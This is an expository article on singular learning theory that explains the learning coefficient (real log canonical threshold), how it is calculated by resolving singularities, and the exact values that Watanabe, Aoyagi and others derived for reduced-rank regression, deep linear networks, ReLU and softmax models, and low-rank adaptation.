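# The Japanese school of real log canonical threshold calculation in singular learning theory

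## What the learning coefficient is and how it is calculated

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models with redundant parameters, in which many different parameter settings describe the data equally well. Examples include neural networks, mixtures of distributions, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations. Classical statistics measures the size of a model by its number of parameters, $d$, which enters the standard formulas as $d/2$. For a redundant model, $d/2$ is usually too large, and singular learning theory replaces it with the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The learning coefficient is a positive rational number, and finding its exact value for a particular model usually takes a long calculation with polynomials.

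Many of the exact values come from a small group in Japan. Sumio Watanabe moved to the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 1997, according to his curriculum vitae. His ML Anthology publication list, *Watanabe, Sumio*, includes algebraic papers from 1999 onwards and a 2003 paper with Keisuke Yamazaki, who worked with him there. Miki Aoyagi calculated the coefficient of reduced-rank regression with Watanabe and later, alone, that of deep linear networks. Her entry in the Japanese grant database KAKEN, *青柳 美輝 Aoyagi Miki*, lists her at Sophia University in 2004 and 2005 and at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2006. She then moved to Nihon University, where she is now a professor. Yuki Kurumadani, at Osaka University, has more recently been looking for formulas that cover many models at once.

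### The average error and the two formulas

A statistical model is a family of distributions $p(x\mid w)$, with a parameter $w$ that ranges over a compact set $W$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The data are $n$ independent draws $X_1,\dots,X_n$ from a true distribution $q(x)$. Before seeing them, a Bayesian puts a prior density $\varphi(w)$ on the parameters. The average error of a parameter is the relative entropy from the truth to the model,

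$$K(w)=\int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid w)}\,dx .$$

$K(w)$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the model matches the true distribution. Most of the theorems assume that the set $W_0$ of parameters with $K(w)=0$ is not empty. Below, $w_0$ is any point in $W_0$.

In the regular case, $W_0$ is a single point inside $W$, and the Fisher information matrix there (the matrix of second derivatives of $K$) is positive definite, so $K$ is bowl-shaped near that point. A model is singular if different parameters can give the same distribution, or if its Fisher matrix is not positive definite everywhere. A simple example is a regression of $y$ on $x$ with slope $ab$ and Gaussian noise, when the true slope is zero. Here $K$ is a constant times $a^2b^2$, so $W_0$ is the cross formed by the two axes, and the Fisher matrix is not positive definite at any point on it.

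Watanabe's main theorem concerns the free energy, minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to choose between models (smaller is better). Older papers call it the stochastic complexity. It behaves for large $n$ as

$$F_n=-\log\int\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;=\; nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the data at $w_0$, and the integer $m\ge 1$ is the multiplicity (Aoyagi writes $\theta$). His other theorem concerns the Bayesian generalisation error, the relative entropy from the truth to the predictive distribution that one gets by averaging the model over the posterior. Its expected value is about $\lambda/n$. The two are close relatives: the expected generalisation error at $n$ equals the expected free energy at $n+1$ minus that at $n$, once the entropy of the truth is out of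 the way, and $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n$ is about $\lambda/n$. Differencing an asymptotic formula is not a proof, though, and Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, adds a moment condition on the log-likelihood ratio for this second result. Both theorems need that ratio to be analytic in $w$, and a prior with compact support whose edges analytic functions cut out.

In a regular model, $d/2$ comes from the volume of the region where the error $K(w)$ is below about $1/n$. Nearly all of the integral comes from this region, since the factor $e^{-nK(w)}$ is tiny elsewhere, so the penalty in the free energy is roughly minus the logarithm of the region's prior volume. When $K$ is bowl-shaped, the region $K(w)<\varepsilon$ is an ellipsoid with $d$ axes, each of length proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/n$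 gives a penalty of $\frac d2\log n$, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

In a singular model the region is larger and shrinks more slowly, which makes the exponent smaller. In *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, Kurumadani (2024) quotes the general bound $\lambda\le d/2$ for a prior that is positive on $W_0$, and suggests reading $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default choice, does not meet this condition because it vanishes at singularities, and Watanabe (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that $\lambda$ is then at least $d/2$. So $\lambda$ depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, although the prior's exact shape makes no difference as long as it is positive and bounded near $W_0$.

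### Three definitions of one number

The volume argument already contains a definition. Let $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the set where $K(w)<\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)\;\propto\;\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

so $\lambda$ is the limit of $\log\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)/\log\varepsilon$, a kind of dimension for the set of true parameters.

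Watanabe reached the free energy through a zeta function,

$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The integral converges when $z$ has positive real part, and the function extends to the whole complex plane except for poles on the negative real axis. The largest pole is $-\lambda$, with order $m$. The density $v(t)$ of prior mass at error level $t$ connects $\zeta(z)$ to the volume. The Mellin transform of $v(t)$ is $\zeta(z)$, and its Laplace transform is the integral of $e^{-nK}\varphi$. A pole of order $m$ at $-\lambda$ corresponds to a leading term $t^{\lambda-1}(-\log t)^{m-1}$ in $v(t)$. Aoyagi (2008) outlines the proof this way in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*.

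Neither definition is much use for a complicated $K$. The one for working with comes from resolution of singularities. Hironaka proved in 1964 that there is always a change of coordinates $w=g(u)$, possibly with several overlapping charts, after which $K$ is locally a product of powers:

$$K(g(u))=u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d},\qquad \varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)|=b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|,\quad b(u)>0 .$$

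Here $2k_j$ is the power of $u_j$ in the error, a measure of how flat $K$ is near $u_j=0$. The integer $h_j$ is the power of $u_j$ in the Jacobian determinant $|g'(u)|$ (times the prior, if the prior vanishes there), which measures how strongly the substitution squashes volume. Then

$$\lambda=\min_{\text{charts}}\;\min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

with the ratio taken as infinite if $k_j=0$, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that attain the minimum together in one chart. The reason is a line of calculus. With everything a product of powers, the zeta function splits into integrals $\int_0^1u^{2kz+h}\,du=1/(2kz+h+1)$, each with a pole at $z=-(h+1)/2k$. Two coordinates with the same ratio give a double pole. A given $K$ has infinitely many resolutions, and all of them yield the same $\lambda$ and $m$. (Kurumadani writes $k$ for the whole exponent, so his ratio is $(h+1)/k$.)

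### Three examples

Start with $K=x^2+y^2$, the error, up to a constant, of a regular model with two parameters. It is a sum, and a blow-up turns it into a product. In one chart put $x=u$, $y=uv$, where $v$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. Then

$$K=u^2(1+v^2),\qquad dx\,dy=|u|\,du\,dv .$$

The factor $1+v^2$ is never zero, so it doesn't affect the poles. The coordinate $u$ has $2k=2$ and $h=1$, so its ratio is $(1+1)/2=1$, while $v$ has $k=0$ and contributes no pole. This chart misses the vertical direction, where the slope is infinite. A second chart, $x=uv$, $y=v$, covers it and by symmetry gives 1 again. So $\lambda=1=d/2$ and $m=1$, which agrees with the area $\pi\varepsilon$ of a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

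The regression with slope $ab$ has $K=x^2y^2$ up to a constant, writing $x$ and $y$ for $a$ and $b$. This is already a product of powers of the coordinates, so it needs no blow-up. Both coordinates have $2k=2$ and $h=0$, so both ratios are $1/2$, which gives $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. On the unit square the zeta function is $1/(2z+1)^2$, which has a double pole at $z=-1/2$. The area where $x^2y^2<\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1-\tfrac12\log\varepsilon)$. The logarithm comes from the crossing point, where $m=2$. Elsewhere on the cross $xy=0$, $K$ behaves like the square of a single coordinate, which gives the same exponent $1/2$ but $m=1$. The penalty in the free energy is $\frac12\log n-\log\log n$, compared with $\log n$ for a regular model with two parameters.

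One blow-up is not enough for $K=x^2+y^4$. The chart $x=u$, $y=uv$ gives $u^2(1+u^2v^4)$, which is fine. The other, $x=uv$, $y=v$, gives $v^2(u^2+v^2)$, and the bracket still vanishes at $u=v=0$. Blowing up that point, with $u=s$, $v=st$ in one chart and $u=st$, $v=t$ in the other, finishes the job:

| Chart | Substitution | $K$ | Jacobian | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x=u,\ y=uv$ | $u^2(1+u^2v^4)$ | $u$ | $u$: $2/2=1$ |
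| B, away from $u=v=0$ | $x=uv,\ y=v$ | $v^2(u^2+v^2)$ | $v$ | $v$: $2/2=1$ |
| B1 | $x=s^2t,\ y=st$ | $s^4t^2(1+t^2)$ | $s^2t$ | $s$: $3/4$; $t$: $2/2=1$ |
| B2 | $x=st^2,\ y=t$ | $t^4(1+s^2)$ | $t^2$ | $t$: $3/4$ |

The minimum is $\lambda=3/4$, with $m=1$. As a check, the region $K<\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ wide and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ high.

*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) includes a model whose error has this shape. The model is a mixture of two binomial distributions with two trials each, and the true distribution is a single binomial with success probability one half. Near equal weights, changing one component's success probability has, to first order, the same effect as changing the other's. Only one combination of the two therefore enters $K$ as a square. The remaining direction enters at the fourth power, and the mixing weight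 has no effect while the components coincide. The same charts give a learning coefficient of $3/4$ at that point, compared with $3/2$ for a regular model with three parameters.

Kurumadani's semi-regular paper gives a general version. Suppose that at some point the Fisher matrix has rank $r$, and that in the other $d-r$ directions the log-likelihood ratio first changes at order $s$. Under a linear-independence condition on the derivatives, the learning coefficient at that point is $\lambda=\frac12\left(r+\frac{d-r}{s}\right)$, so each of these $d-r$ directions contributes $1/s$ as much as an ordinary one.

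### From a model to a set of blow-ups

All three examples can be solved faster with two rules that Watanabe lists for functions of separate variables. If the errors add, their coefficients add, and if the errors multiply, the product has the smaller coefficient. Since $x^2$ has $1/2$ and $y^4$ has $1/4$, $x^2 + y^4$ has $3/4$. The parameters of a network, however, do not separate. They occur in sums of products, with every weight in many terms, and most of the work is separating them before the first blow-up.

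The calculation usually starts by removing the integral from $K$. In a regression with Gaussian noise, $K(w)$ is half the average of $h(x,w)^2$ over the inputs, where $h$ is the difference between the model's output and the true one. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves that if $h$ is a polynomial in $x$, this average lies between two positive constants times the sum of the squares of the coefficients of $h$, which are functions of $w$ alone. The average is a quadratic form in these coefficients with a positive definite matrix, and the constants are the matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Constant factors change neither $\lambda$ nor $m$, so the sum of squares can replace $K$, and the distribution of the inputs no longer matters.

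The remaining function is $f_1^2+\dots+f_r^2$, where the $f_i$ are functions of the parameters. The ideal generated by the $f_i$ is the set of all combinations $c_1f_1+\dots+c_rf_r$ with analytic coefficients $c_i$. A lemma of Aoyagi shows that if $g_1,\dots,g_s$ generate the same ideal, then $g_1^2+\dots+g_s^2$ has the same $\lambda$ and $m$. This is because each $g_j$ is a combination of the $f_i$ with bounded coefficients, so the sum of the $g_j^2$ is at most a constant times the sum of the $f_i^2$, and the same holds with the $f_i$ and $g_j$ swapped. One can therefore subtract multiples of one generator from another, or drop any generator that the rest produce, much as in row reduction of a matrix. For example, a network with a single hidden unit, $a\tanh(bx)$, has a power series in $x$ with coefficients proportional to $ab$, $ab^3$, $ab^5$ and so on, which are all multiples of $ab$.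 If the true output is zero, the ideal is therefore $\langle ab\rangle$, and $\lambda$ and $m$ are the same as for $x^2y^2$ above.

Definitions of the threshold differ by a factor of two between papers. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025), by Mathias Drton and colleagues, defines the threshold of an ideal with the exponent $-z/2$ on the sum of squares, and Graziani (2026) notes in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* that this gives $2\lambda$. The ideal $\langle x,y\rangle$ has threshold 2 in that convention and 1 in Aoyagi's.

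After simplification, one blows up repeatedly until the function is a product of powers in every chart. Whether this succeeds depends on the choice of centre. In the binomial mixture, the true parameters near the chosen point form a line because the mixing weight is free. Blowing up along the whole line works, but Kurumadani points out that blow-ups centred at the single point can never succeed, since other zeros of $K$ lie arbitrarily close to it.

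The calculation must cover every chart at every point of $W_0$, because $\lambda$ is the minimum over all of them. Any single ratio is only an upper bound. In the table, chart A gives 1, but the true value is $3/4$, which comes from another chart. Similarly, the exponent at one chosen true parameter, called its local learning coefficient, is at least $\lambda$ and may be larger. A proof that a value equals $\lambda$ must therefore check all charts and points or establish a lower bound another way, for instance by comparing $K$ with a smaller function whose coefficient is known. Many results in the literature are upper bounds for this reason. These bounds are still useful, and Kurumadani's formula is meant to give them with little computation at non-singular points of $W_0$, which make up most of the set.

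### Why the standard tools fell short, and what a computer can now do

Hironaka's theorem comes with an algorithm that a computer could in principle apply to $K$, but the best known bound on its complexity is far too large to be useful. Algebraic geometers have quicker methods for special cases, but Aoyagi lists several reasons why learning models are not among those cases.

Most of the theory of log canonical thresholds concerns complex numbers, where thresholds never exceed 1, whereas a regular model with three parameters already has $\lambda=3/2$. Over the complex numbers, one can also compute the threshold without resolution, as minus the largest root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, which comes from differential operators acting on powers of the function. The number $-\lambda$ is also a root of that polynomial, but not always the largest, and there is no known way to tell which root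 it is. Classical results also often require isolated singular points, but those of $W_0$ usually form curves and surfaces that have crossings of their own.

The last obstacle is degeneracy of the Newton polyhedron. In two variables, the polyhedron is built by plotting the exponents of each monomial of $K$ as a point, attaching a copy of the positive quadrant to each point, and taking the convex hull. If the diagonal enters this region at $(\delta,\delta)$, then in good cases $\lambda=1/\delta$. For $x^2+y^4$, $\delta=4/3$, which correctly gives $\lambda=3/4$. In tilted coordinates, the same function becomes $(x+y)^2+y^4$. The diagonal now enters at $(1,1)$, so the formula wrongly gives $\lambda=1$. The error arises because the polyhedron depends only on which monomials occur, and not on whether $x^2$, $2xy$ and $y^2$ combine into a perfect square. Learning models often produce such hidden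 squares, because two hidden units or two mixture components can contribute to the model in the same way.

Models with two parameters have had an exact algorithm since August 2026, given in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026). It automates the search for suitable coordinates. The program draws the Newton polygon and checks whether the polynomial attached to any edge has a root of multiplicity greater than $\delta$, which is the sign of a hidden power. If none does, it returns $1/\delta$. Otherwise it replaces $y$ by $y+bx^p$, with $b$ and $p$ read off from that root, and repeats the check. The idea goes back to Varchenko in 1976, but his procedure can run forever because the full correction may be an infinite power series. The 2026 paper adds a stopping rule: for a polynomial of degree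 $d_x$ in $x$ and $d_y$ in $y$, fewer than $(d_y+\frac12)d_x$ rounds suffice, and if a hidden power still remains, $\lambda$ is one over its multiplicity.

The method was tested on small networks that square their activations and reuse one two-parameter weight matrix in every layer. When the true output is zero, the exact learning coefficients at the origin for one to five layers are $3/4$, $1/4$, $3/28$, $1/20$ and $3/124$. The five-layer calculation took under four minutes, mostly to expand the polynomial. With cubed activations, it did not finish within an hour.

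The input must be a polynomial equivalent to $K$, which the sum-of-squares step supplies for models of this kind, and the output is the local coefficient at the origin. Finding $\lambda$ requires repeating the calculation at finitely many other points of $W_0$, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues leave open how to adapt it to points with irrational coordinates. The restriction to two parameters looks harder to remove, because Varchenko's coordinate changes do not extend readily to higher dimensions, where they know of no algorithm that avoids a full resolution. Even a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has eight parameters.

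## Exact values for reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks

A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs computes $y=BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are $2\times2$ matrices. The network has eight parameters, but it represents the same functions as a single $2\times2$ matrix $C=BA$, which has only four entries. Replacing $A$ with $PA$ and $B$ with $BP^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $P$, leaves the product $BA$ unchanged, so every setting of the weights belongs to a family of equivalent settings.

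This redundancy would be easy to handle if the optimal parameters formed a smooth surface, because one could ignore the directions along it and count the others. They do when the rank of the true map equals the number of hidden units, but not when it is lower. For instance, when the true map is zero, there are three ways to get $BA=0$: $A$ is zero and $B$ is anything, $B$ is zero and $A$ is anything, or both have rank one and $B$ sends the image of $A$ to zero. The first two sets have dimension four, the third has dimension five, and all three meet at the origin. In *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya note that the set of equivalent weights of a linear network is usually not a manifold, and divide it by rank into manifolds of different dimensions.

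Small changes $\dot A$ and $\dot B$ change the product $BA$ by $\dot BA+B\dot A$ to first order, and *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) gives the corresponding sum for any number of factors. At $A=B=0$ this first-order change is zero for every $\dot A$ and $\dot B$, so the lowest-order terms of $K$ there are of fourth order.

### Two matrices

*Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) gives $\lambda$ and $m$ for two matrices of any size and a true map of any rank. The network has $H_1$ inputs, $H_2$ hidden units and $H_3$ outputs, and the true map $C_0$ has rank $r$. Up to constant factors, $K$ is the sum of the squared entries of $BA-C_0$.

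A change of coordinates first separates off $r(H_1+H_3-r)$ parameters that enter $K$ as ordinary squares. This is the dimension of the set of rank-$r$ matrices, so it is the cost of specifying the true map, and each of these parameters adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$. What remains is the problem $B'A'=0$ for smaller matrices, whose sizes are the excess widths $e_s=H_s-r$. Hence

$$\lambda=\tfrac12\,r(H_1+H_3-r)+\lambda_{\text{excess}},$$

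and the second term has four cases:

| Excess widths | $\lambda_{\text{excess}}$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| None exceeds the sum of the other two | $\frac18\left(2e_1e_2+2e_1e_3+2e_2e_3-e_1^2-e_2^2-e_3^2\right)$, plus $\frac18$ if $e_1+e_2+e_3$ is odd | 1 if the sum is even, 2 if odd |
| Many outputs: $e_3>e_1+e_2$ | $\frac12e_1e_2$ | 1 |
| Many inputs: $e_1>e_2+e_3$ | $\frac12e_2e_3$ | 1 |
| Wide hidden layer: $e_2>e_1+e_3$ | $\frac12e_1e_3$ | 1 |

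In the last case, $\lambda=\frac12H_1H_3$, the value for ordinary regression with a single matrix, and adding hidden units does not increase it. With two inputs, two outputs and a true map of zero, $\lambda$ is 1, $3/2$, 2 and 2 for one to four hidden units, while half the parameter count is 2, 4, 6 and 8.

The values come from a recursive blow-up. Take the chart where the top-left entry $u$ of $A'$ is the largest, and divide all of $A'$ by $u$. A factor $u$ comes out of every equation and the Jacobian is $u^{e_1e_2-1}$, so the ratio for $u$ is $e_1e_2/2$. The rescaled matrix has a 1 in its corner. Row and column operations, which leave the ideal unchanged, use this 1 to clear the rest of its row and column. The equations then split into $e_3$ single coordinates and a product of smaller matrices, with $e_1$ and $e_2$ each reduced by one. The next blow-up scales the $e_3$ coordinates together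 with the smaller $A'$, and the process repeats. The ratio after $s$ rounds is half of

$$s\,e_3+(e_1-s)(e_2-s),$$

and $\lambda_{\text{excess}}$ is the smallest of these ratios for $s$ from 0 to the smaller of $e_1$ and $e_2$. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the 2005 theorem as a minimum of this kind.

The expression is a count of equations. A matrix $A'$ of rank $s$ must satisfy $(e_1-s)(e_2-s)$ of them, and $B'$ must satisfy another $s\,e_3$ to send the image of $A'$ to zero. The total is quadratic in $s$, and the lowest point of its parabola lies inside the allowed range in the first case of the table and outside it in the other three. If the lowest point falls halfway between two integers, two successive rounds tie and their coordinates appear together in one chart, so $m=2$.

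These blow-ups take place where $A'$ and $B'$ are both zero. No other optimal point has a smaller coefficient, because a change of basis can move any other optimal point arbitrarily close to this one without changing its coefficient, and nearby points have coefficients at least as large as the one here.

The theorem also helps give the exact $\lambda$ for latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model in which each document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a distribution over words. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Hayashi, 2020) shows that with $V$ words in the vocabulary, $D$ documents, $T$ topics and $T_0$ true topics, $\lambda$ is $(V-1)/2$ plus the reduced-rank value for widths $D-1$, $T-1$, $V-1$ and rank $T_0-1$. Each size drops by one because probabilities sum to one. Among the earlier results that Hayashi reviews, only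 the one for reduced-rank regression was exact in all cases.

### Any depth and any widths

Aoyagi extended the theorem in 2024 to a product of $L$ matrices, $A_L\cdots A_1$, with layer widths $H_1,\dots,H_{L+1}$. Aoyagi restated it in 2025. As before, $r$ is the rank of the true map and $e_s=H_s-r$ are the excess widths. The formula uses only a selected set $\mathcal M$ of small excess widths. It has $\ell+1$ members, with sum $S$, and the selection rule is

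$$S\ge \ell e_s\ \text{ for members},\qquad S<\ell e_s\ \text{ for all others},$$

where every member is smaller than every non-member. Let $M$ be $S/\ell$ rounded up to an integer, and let $a=S-(M-1)\ell$, which lies between 1 and $\ell$. Then

$$\lambda=\frac{r(H_1+H_{L+1}-r)}2+\frac{1}{4\ell}S^2-\frac14\sum_{s\in\mathcal M}e_s^2+\frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell},\qquad m=a(\ell-a)+1.$$

The first term again comes from specifying the true map. The next two come from the excess widths, and the last is a rounding correction that vanishes when $\ell$ divides $S$. If some layer has exactly $r$ units, its excess width is zero and only the first term remains. Adding biases to every layer raises $\lambda$ by half the number of outputs, regardless of depth, because all the biases combine into one constant vector at the output.

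Layers outside $\mathcal M$ do not affect the excess part. For example, $\lambda=6$ when the true map is zero and the network has three layers of four units. Adding any hidden layer with more than six units leaves $\lambda$ at 6, because the new layer is outside $\mathcal M$.

When all widths are 4 and $r=0$, every width is selected, and the values are:

| Depth $L$ | Half the parameter count | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
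|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

For $L=3$, for example, $S=16$ and $\ell=3$, so $M=6$ and $a=1$. The formula gives $256/12-16+2/12=5.5$.

The levelling-off is general. With equal width $H$, $r=0$ and $L\ge H$, we have $S=H(L+1)$, $M=H+1$ and $a=H$, and so

$$\lambda=\frac{H(L-H)+H^2(L+1)^2-H^2L(L+1)}{4L}=\frac{H(H+1)}4 .$$

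The depth cancels out of $\lambda$. A single matrix has $\lambda=H^2/2$, so even unlimited depth does not quite halve the coefficient. The multiplicity, $m=H(L-H)+1$, still grows with depth, but it affects only the $\log\log n$ term.

### Sorting the optimal parameters by rank

In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) investigate why Aoyagi's formula has this form. They find that $\lambda$ is half the codimension of the set of optimal parameters, where the codimension is the number of independent conditions that define the set's largest piece. For a general $K$, half the codimension is only an upper bound. The earlier example $x^2+y^4$ vanishes at one point in the plane, so half the codimension is 1, but $\lambda=3/4$ because $y^4$ is flatter than $y^2$ near zero. Linear networks have no such extra flatness, and the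 paper calls them "mildly singular". It proves the equality by comparing a new formula for the codimension with Aoyagi's formula for $\lambda$, so the proof depends on her theorem.

Their counting argument is easiest to follow for equal widths and a true map of zero. Picture $H$ parallel channels running from input to output. The product is zero only if every channel has a break in some layer. If layer $i$ breaks $c_i$ channels, the matrix $A_i$ has rank $H-c_i$, and the number of conditions is

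$$\tfrac12\Big(H^2+\sum_i c_i^2\Big),\qquad \sum_i c_i=H .$$

Spreading the breaks evenly across the layers requires the fewest conditions. At width 4, a single layer must have all four breaks, which requires 16 conditions. Two layers with two breaks each require 12, three layers with two, one and one require 11, and four layers with one each require 10. A fifth layer cannot reduce the number further because no layer has more than one break, so $\lambda$ stops falling when the depth reaches the width. The rounding correction in Aoyagi's formula comes from cases like $L=3$, where the breaks do not divide evenly.

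The number of cheapest arrangements is the number of largest pieces of the optimal set. At width 4 it happens to equal $m$ for all five depths in the table, but at $L=6$ there are 15 arrangements and $m=9$. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relation between the two. (Their version of the multiplicity formula omits Aoyagi's final $+1$. For two scalar weights, where $K=x^2y^2$, it would give 1 instead of 2.)

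A finer description uses the rank of every partial product $A_j\cdots A_{i+1}$, a table called the rank pattern. Two sets of weights have the same pattern exactly when changes of basis in the layers turn one into the other, so there are finitely many types of optimal point. The pattern of each type determines its codimension. One type lies in the closure of another exactly when none of its ranks is larger than the corresponding rank of the other, so the patterns also determine which pieces of the optimal set pass through a given point.

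This should give the local learning coefficient at every optimal point as half the codimension of the largest piece through that point. In the 2–2–2 network with a true map of zero, the pieces $A=0$ and $B=0$ have codimension 4, and the piece where both matrices have rank one has codimension 3. Where $B=0$ and $A$ is invertible, only the piece $B=0$ passes through the point, and the local coefficient is 2. Where $B=0$ and $A$ has rank one, the codimension-3 piece also passes through the point, and the coefficient is $3/2$. The coefficient is also $3/2$ at the origin, so the origin is not the only point where the local coefficient reaches its global minimum.

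For two matrices, the pointwise rule follows from the 2005 theorem, because the nonzero parts of $A$ and $B$ turn some equations into single coordinates and leave a smaller product to analyse. For greater depths, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi only expected it to hold. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states it as a theorem for networks of equal width. It also notes that points where every matrix and every partial product has rank exactly $r$ always attain the global minimum. At these points, sampling estimates can be tested against a known answer.

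### What the values say about depth

Aoyagi interprets the decrease of $\lambda$ with depth as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well. In the width-4 example, the expected generalisation error is about $8/n$ for one layer and $5/n$ for four, even though the four-layer network has more parameters. This gain comes from the prior, since every depth here represents the same functions. A smooth prior on the separate weight matrices induces a prior on their product that is concentrated near low-rank matrices. For two scalar weights, the density of the product $ab$ goes to infinity at zero. A one-layer regression with this induced prior on its matrix would make identical predictions.

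The advantage of depth therefore depends on the true map having low rank. At width 4, one layer has $\lambda=8$ whatever the true rank. Adding layers can lower $\lambda$ to 5, 6.5 and 7.5 at true ranks 0, 1 and 2. At rank 3 it leaves $\lambda$ at 8, and at rank 4 it has no advantage at all. Real linear relationships rarely have exactly reduced rank, though a map with some very small singular values may behave like a low-rank one until $n$ is large enough to distinguish them from zero.

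The comparison also concerns Bayesian prediction, not prediction from one set of trained weights. Shimizu and Aoyagi's *Singular Value Decomposition and Gradient Descent in Linear Multi-Layer Neural Networks* addresses the separate question of gradient descent, and describes how one-layer and multilayer versions of the same linear model learn differently and reach different solutions. We cannot tell from a small $\lambda$ which solution training will find.

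Aoyagi further suggests that the values help to explain double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The formula is relevant to the second descent because it shows that extra parameters need not hurt prediction, but it does not explain the rise before it. For a fixed true map, $\lambda$ never decreases as hidden layers get wider, and at equal widths it never increases with depth, so it does not peak at an intermediate width or depth. The $\lambda/n$ law also holds for a fixed model as $n$ goes to infinity, whereas the peak in double descent typically appears when the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly.

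### ReLU units and softmax outputs

A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is therefore linear on each region of input space where the same units are active. Aoyagi's 2025 paper uses this to extend the linear values to three-layer networks. It removes units that are inactive for all inputs, divides the remaining hidden units into groups, and gives

$$\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_{\text{lin}}(H_i^{\text{out}},\,H_i^{\text{hid}},\,H^{\text{in}}+1,\,r_i),$$

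where $\lambda_{\text{lin}}$ is the linear-network value and the extra input carries the bias. The multiplicities combine as $m=1+\sum_i(m_i-1)$.

The theorem does not specify how to form the groups or which matrix has the rank $r_i$ corresponding to group $i$. Presumably units belong in the same group if they are active on the same regions, but a unit can share one region with some units and another region with others.

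The proof has a more serious gap. It splits $K$ into integrals over the regions and compares each integral with a sum of squared coefficients, which requires fixed regions, but the regions of a ReLU network move with its weights. For example, let inputs lie between -1 and 1, let the true function be a single ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, and let two hidden units each supply half of it. To the right of both kinks the output is a straight line, and matching its slope and intercept imposes two ordinary squared conditions. Treated as a linear group, the two units have $\lambda_{\text{lin}}=1$. But the kinks can also move apart by a distance $\delta$ while that line stays correct. The output is then wrong by order $\delta$ on a strip of width $\delta$, which adds a term of order $|\delta|^3$ to $K$. The local coefficient is therefore $\frac12+\frac12+\frac13=\frac43$, which no grouping can produce because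 linear-network values are always multiples of one half.

The global $\lambda$ in this example is still 1, because at some optimal parameters one unit produces the whole output and the other is inactive for every input. The formula may therefore give the right minimum in some cases where it fails at particular points. Proving it for ReLU networks in general would require an argument about the moving boundaries. Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) concerns upper bounds instead of exact values.

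The softmax result is better supported. Softmax turns a vector of outputs into probabilities, and adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. Aoyagi proves that replacing the outputs with their differences from the first output does not change $\lambda$ or $m$. A linear network can therefore be treated as having one fewer output, with $r$ now the rank of the true map to the differences. Her model adds Gaussian noise to the probabilities, whereas a classifier normally draws a class from them. The exponent is the same for both if the true probabilities are all positive, because the relative entropy is then comparable to the squared difference in probabilities.

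### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large networks, freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns an update $BA$, a product of two matrices with a small inner width. For a $1000\times1000$ matrix and inner width 8, the update has 16,000 parameters. If the reduced-rank theorem applies, $\lambda$ is 3,992 when the true update is zero and 7,968 when it has the full rank 8. Half the parameter count, 8,000, is therefore close to $\lambda$ for a task that uses the whole adapter, but about twice $\lambda$ for one that needs no update.

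Ferry and colleagues ask when the theorem does apply. They assume a scalar output, a true update that the adapter can represent, and a network whose output changes linearly with the update. The effect of an update on the output then depends on two vectors at the adapted layer: the activations $h(x)$ coming in, and the sensitivities $g(x)$, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. To first order, an update $Z$ changes the network's output by $g(x)^{\top}Zh(x)$. If $S=BA-B_0A_0$ is the difference from the true update, then

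$$K=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(g(x)^{\top}S\,h(x))^2\big].$$

The second-moment matrix of the products $g(x)h(x)^{\top}$, which the paper calls the forward–backward covariance, determines which updates are detectable from the data. If it is positive definite, $K$ is comparable to the sum of squared entries of $S$, and the 2005 values hold. They also hold under the weaker condition that every nonzero matrix of rank at most $k+\rho$ is detectable, because $S$ never exceeds that rank when the inner width is $k$ and the true update has rank $\rho$.

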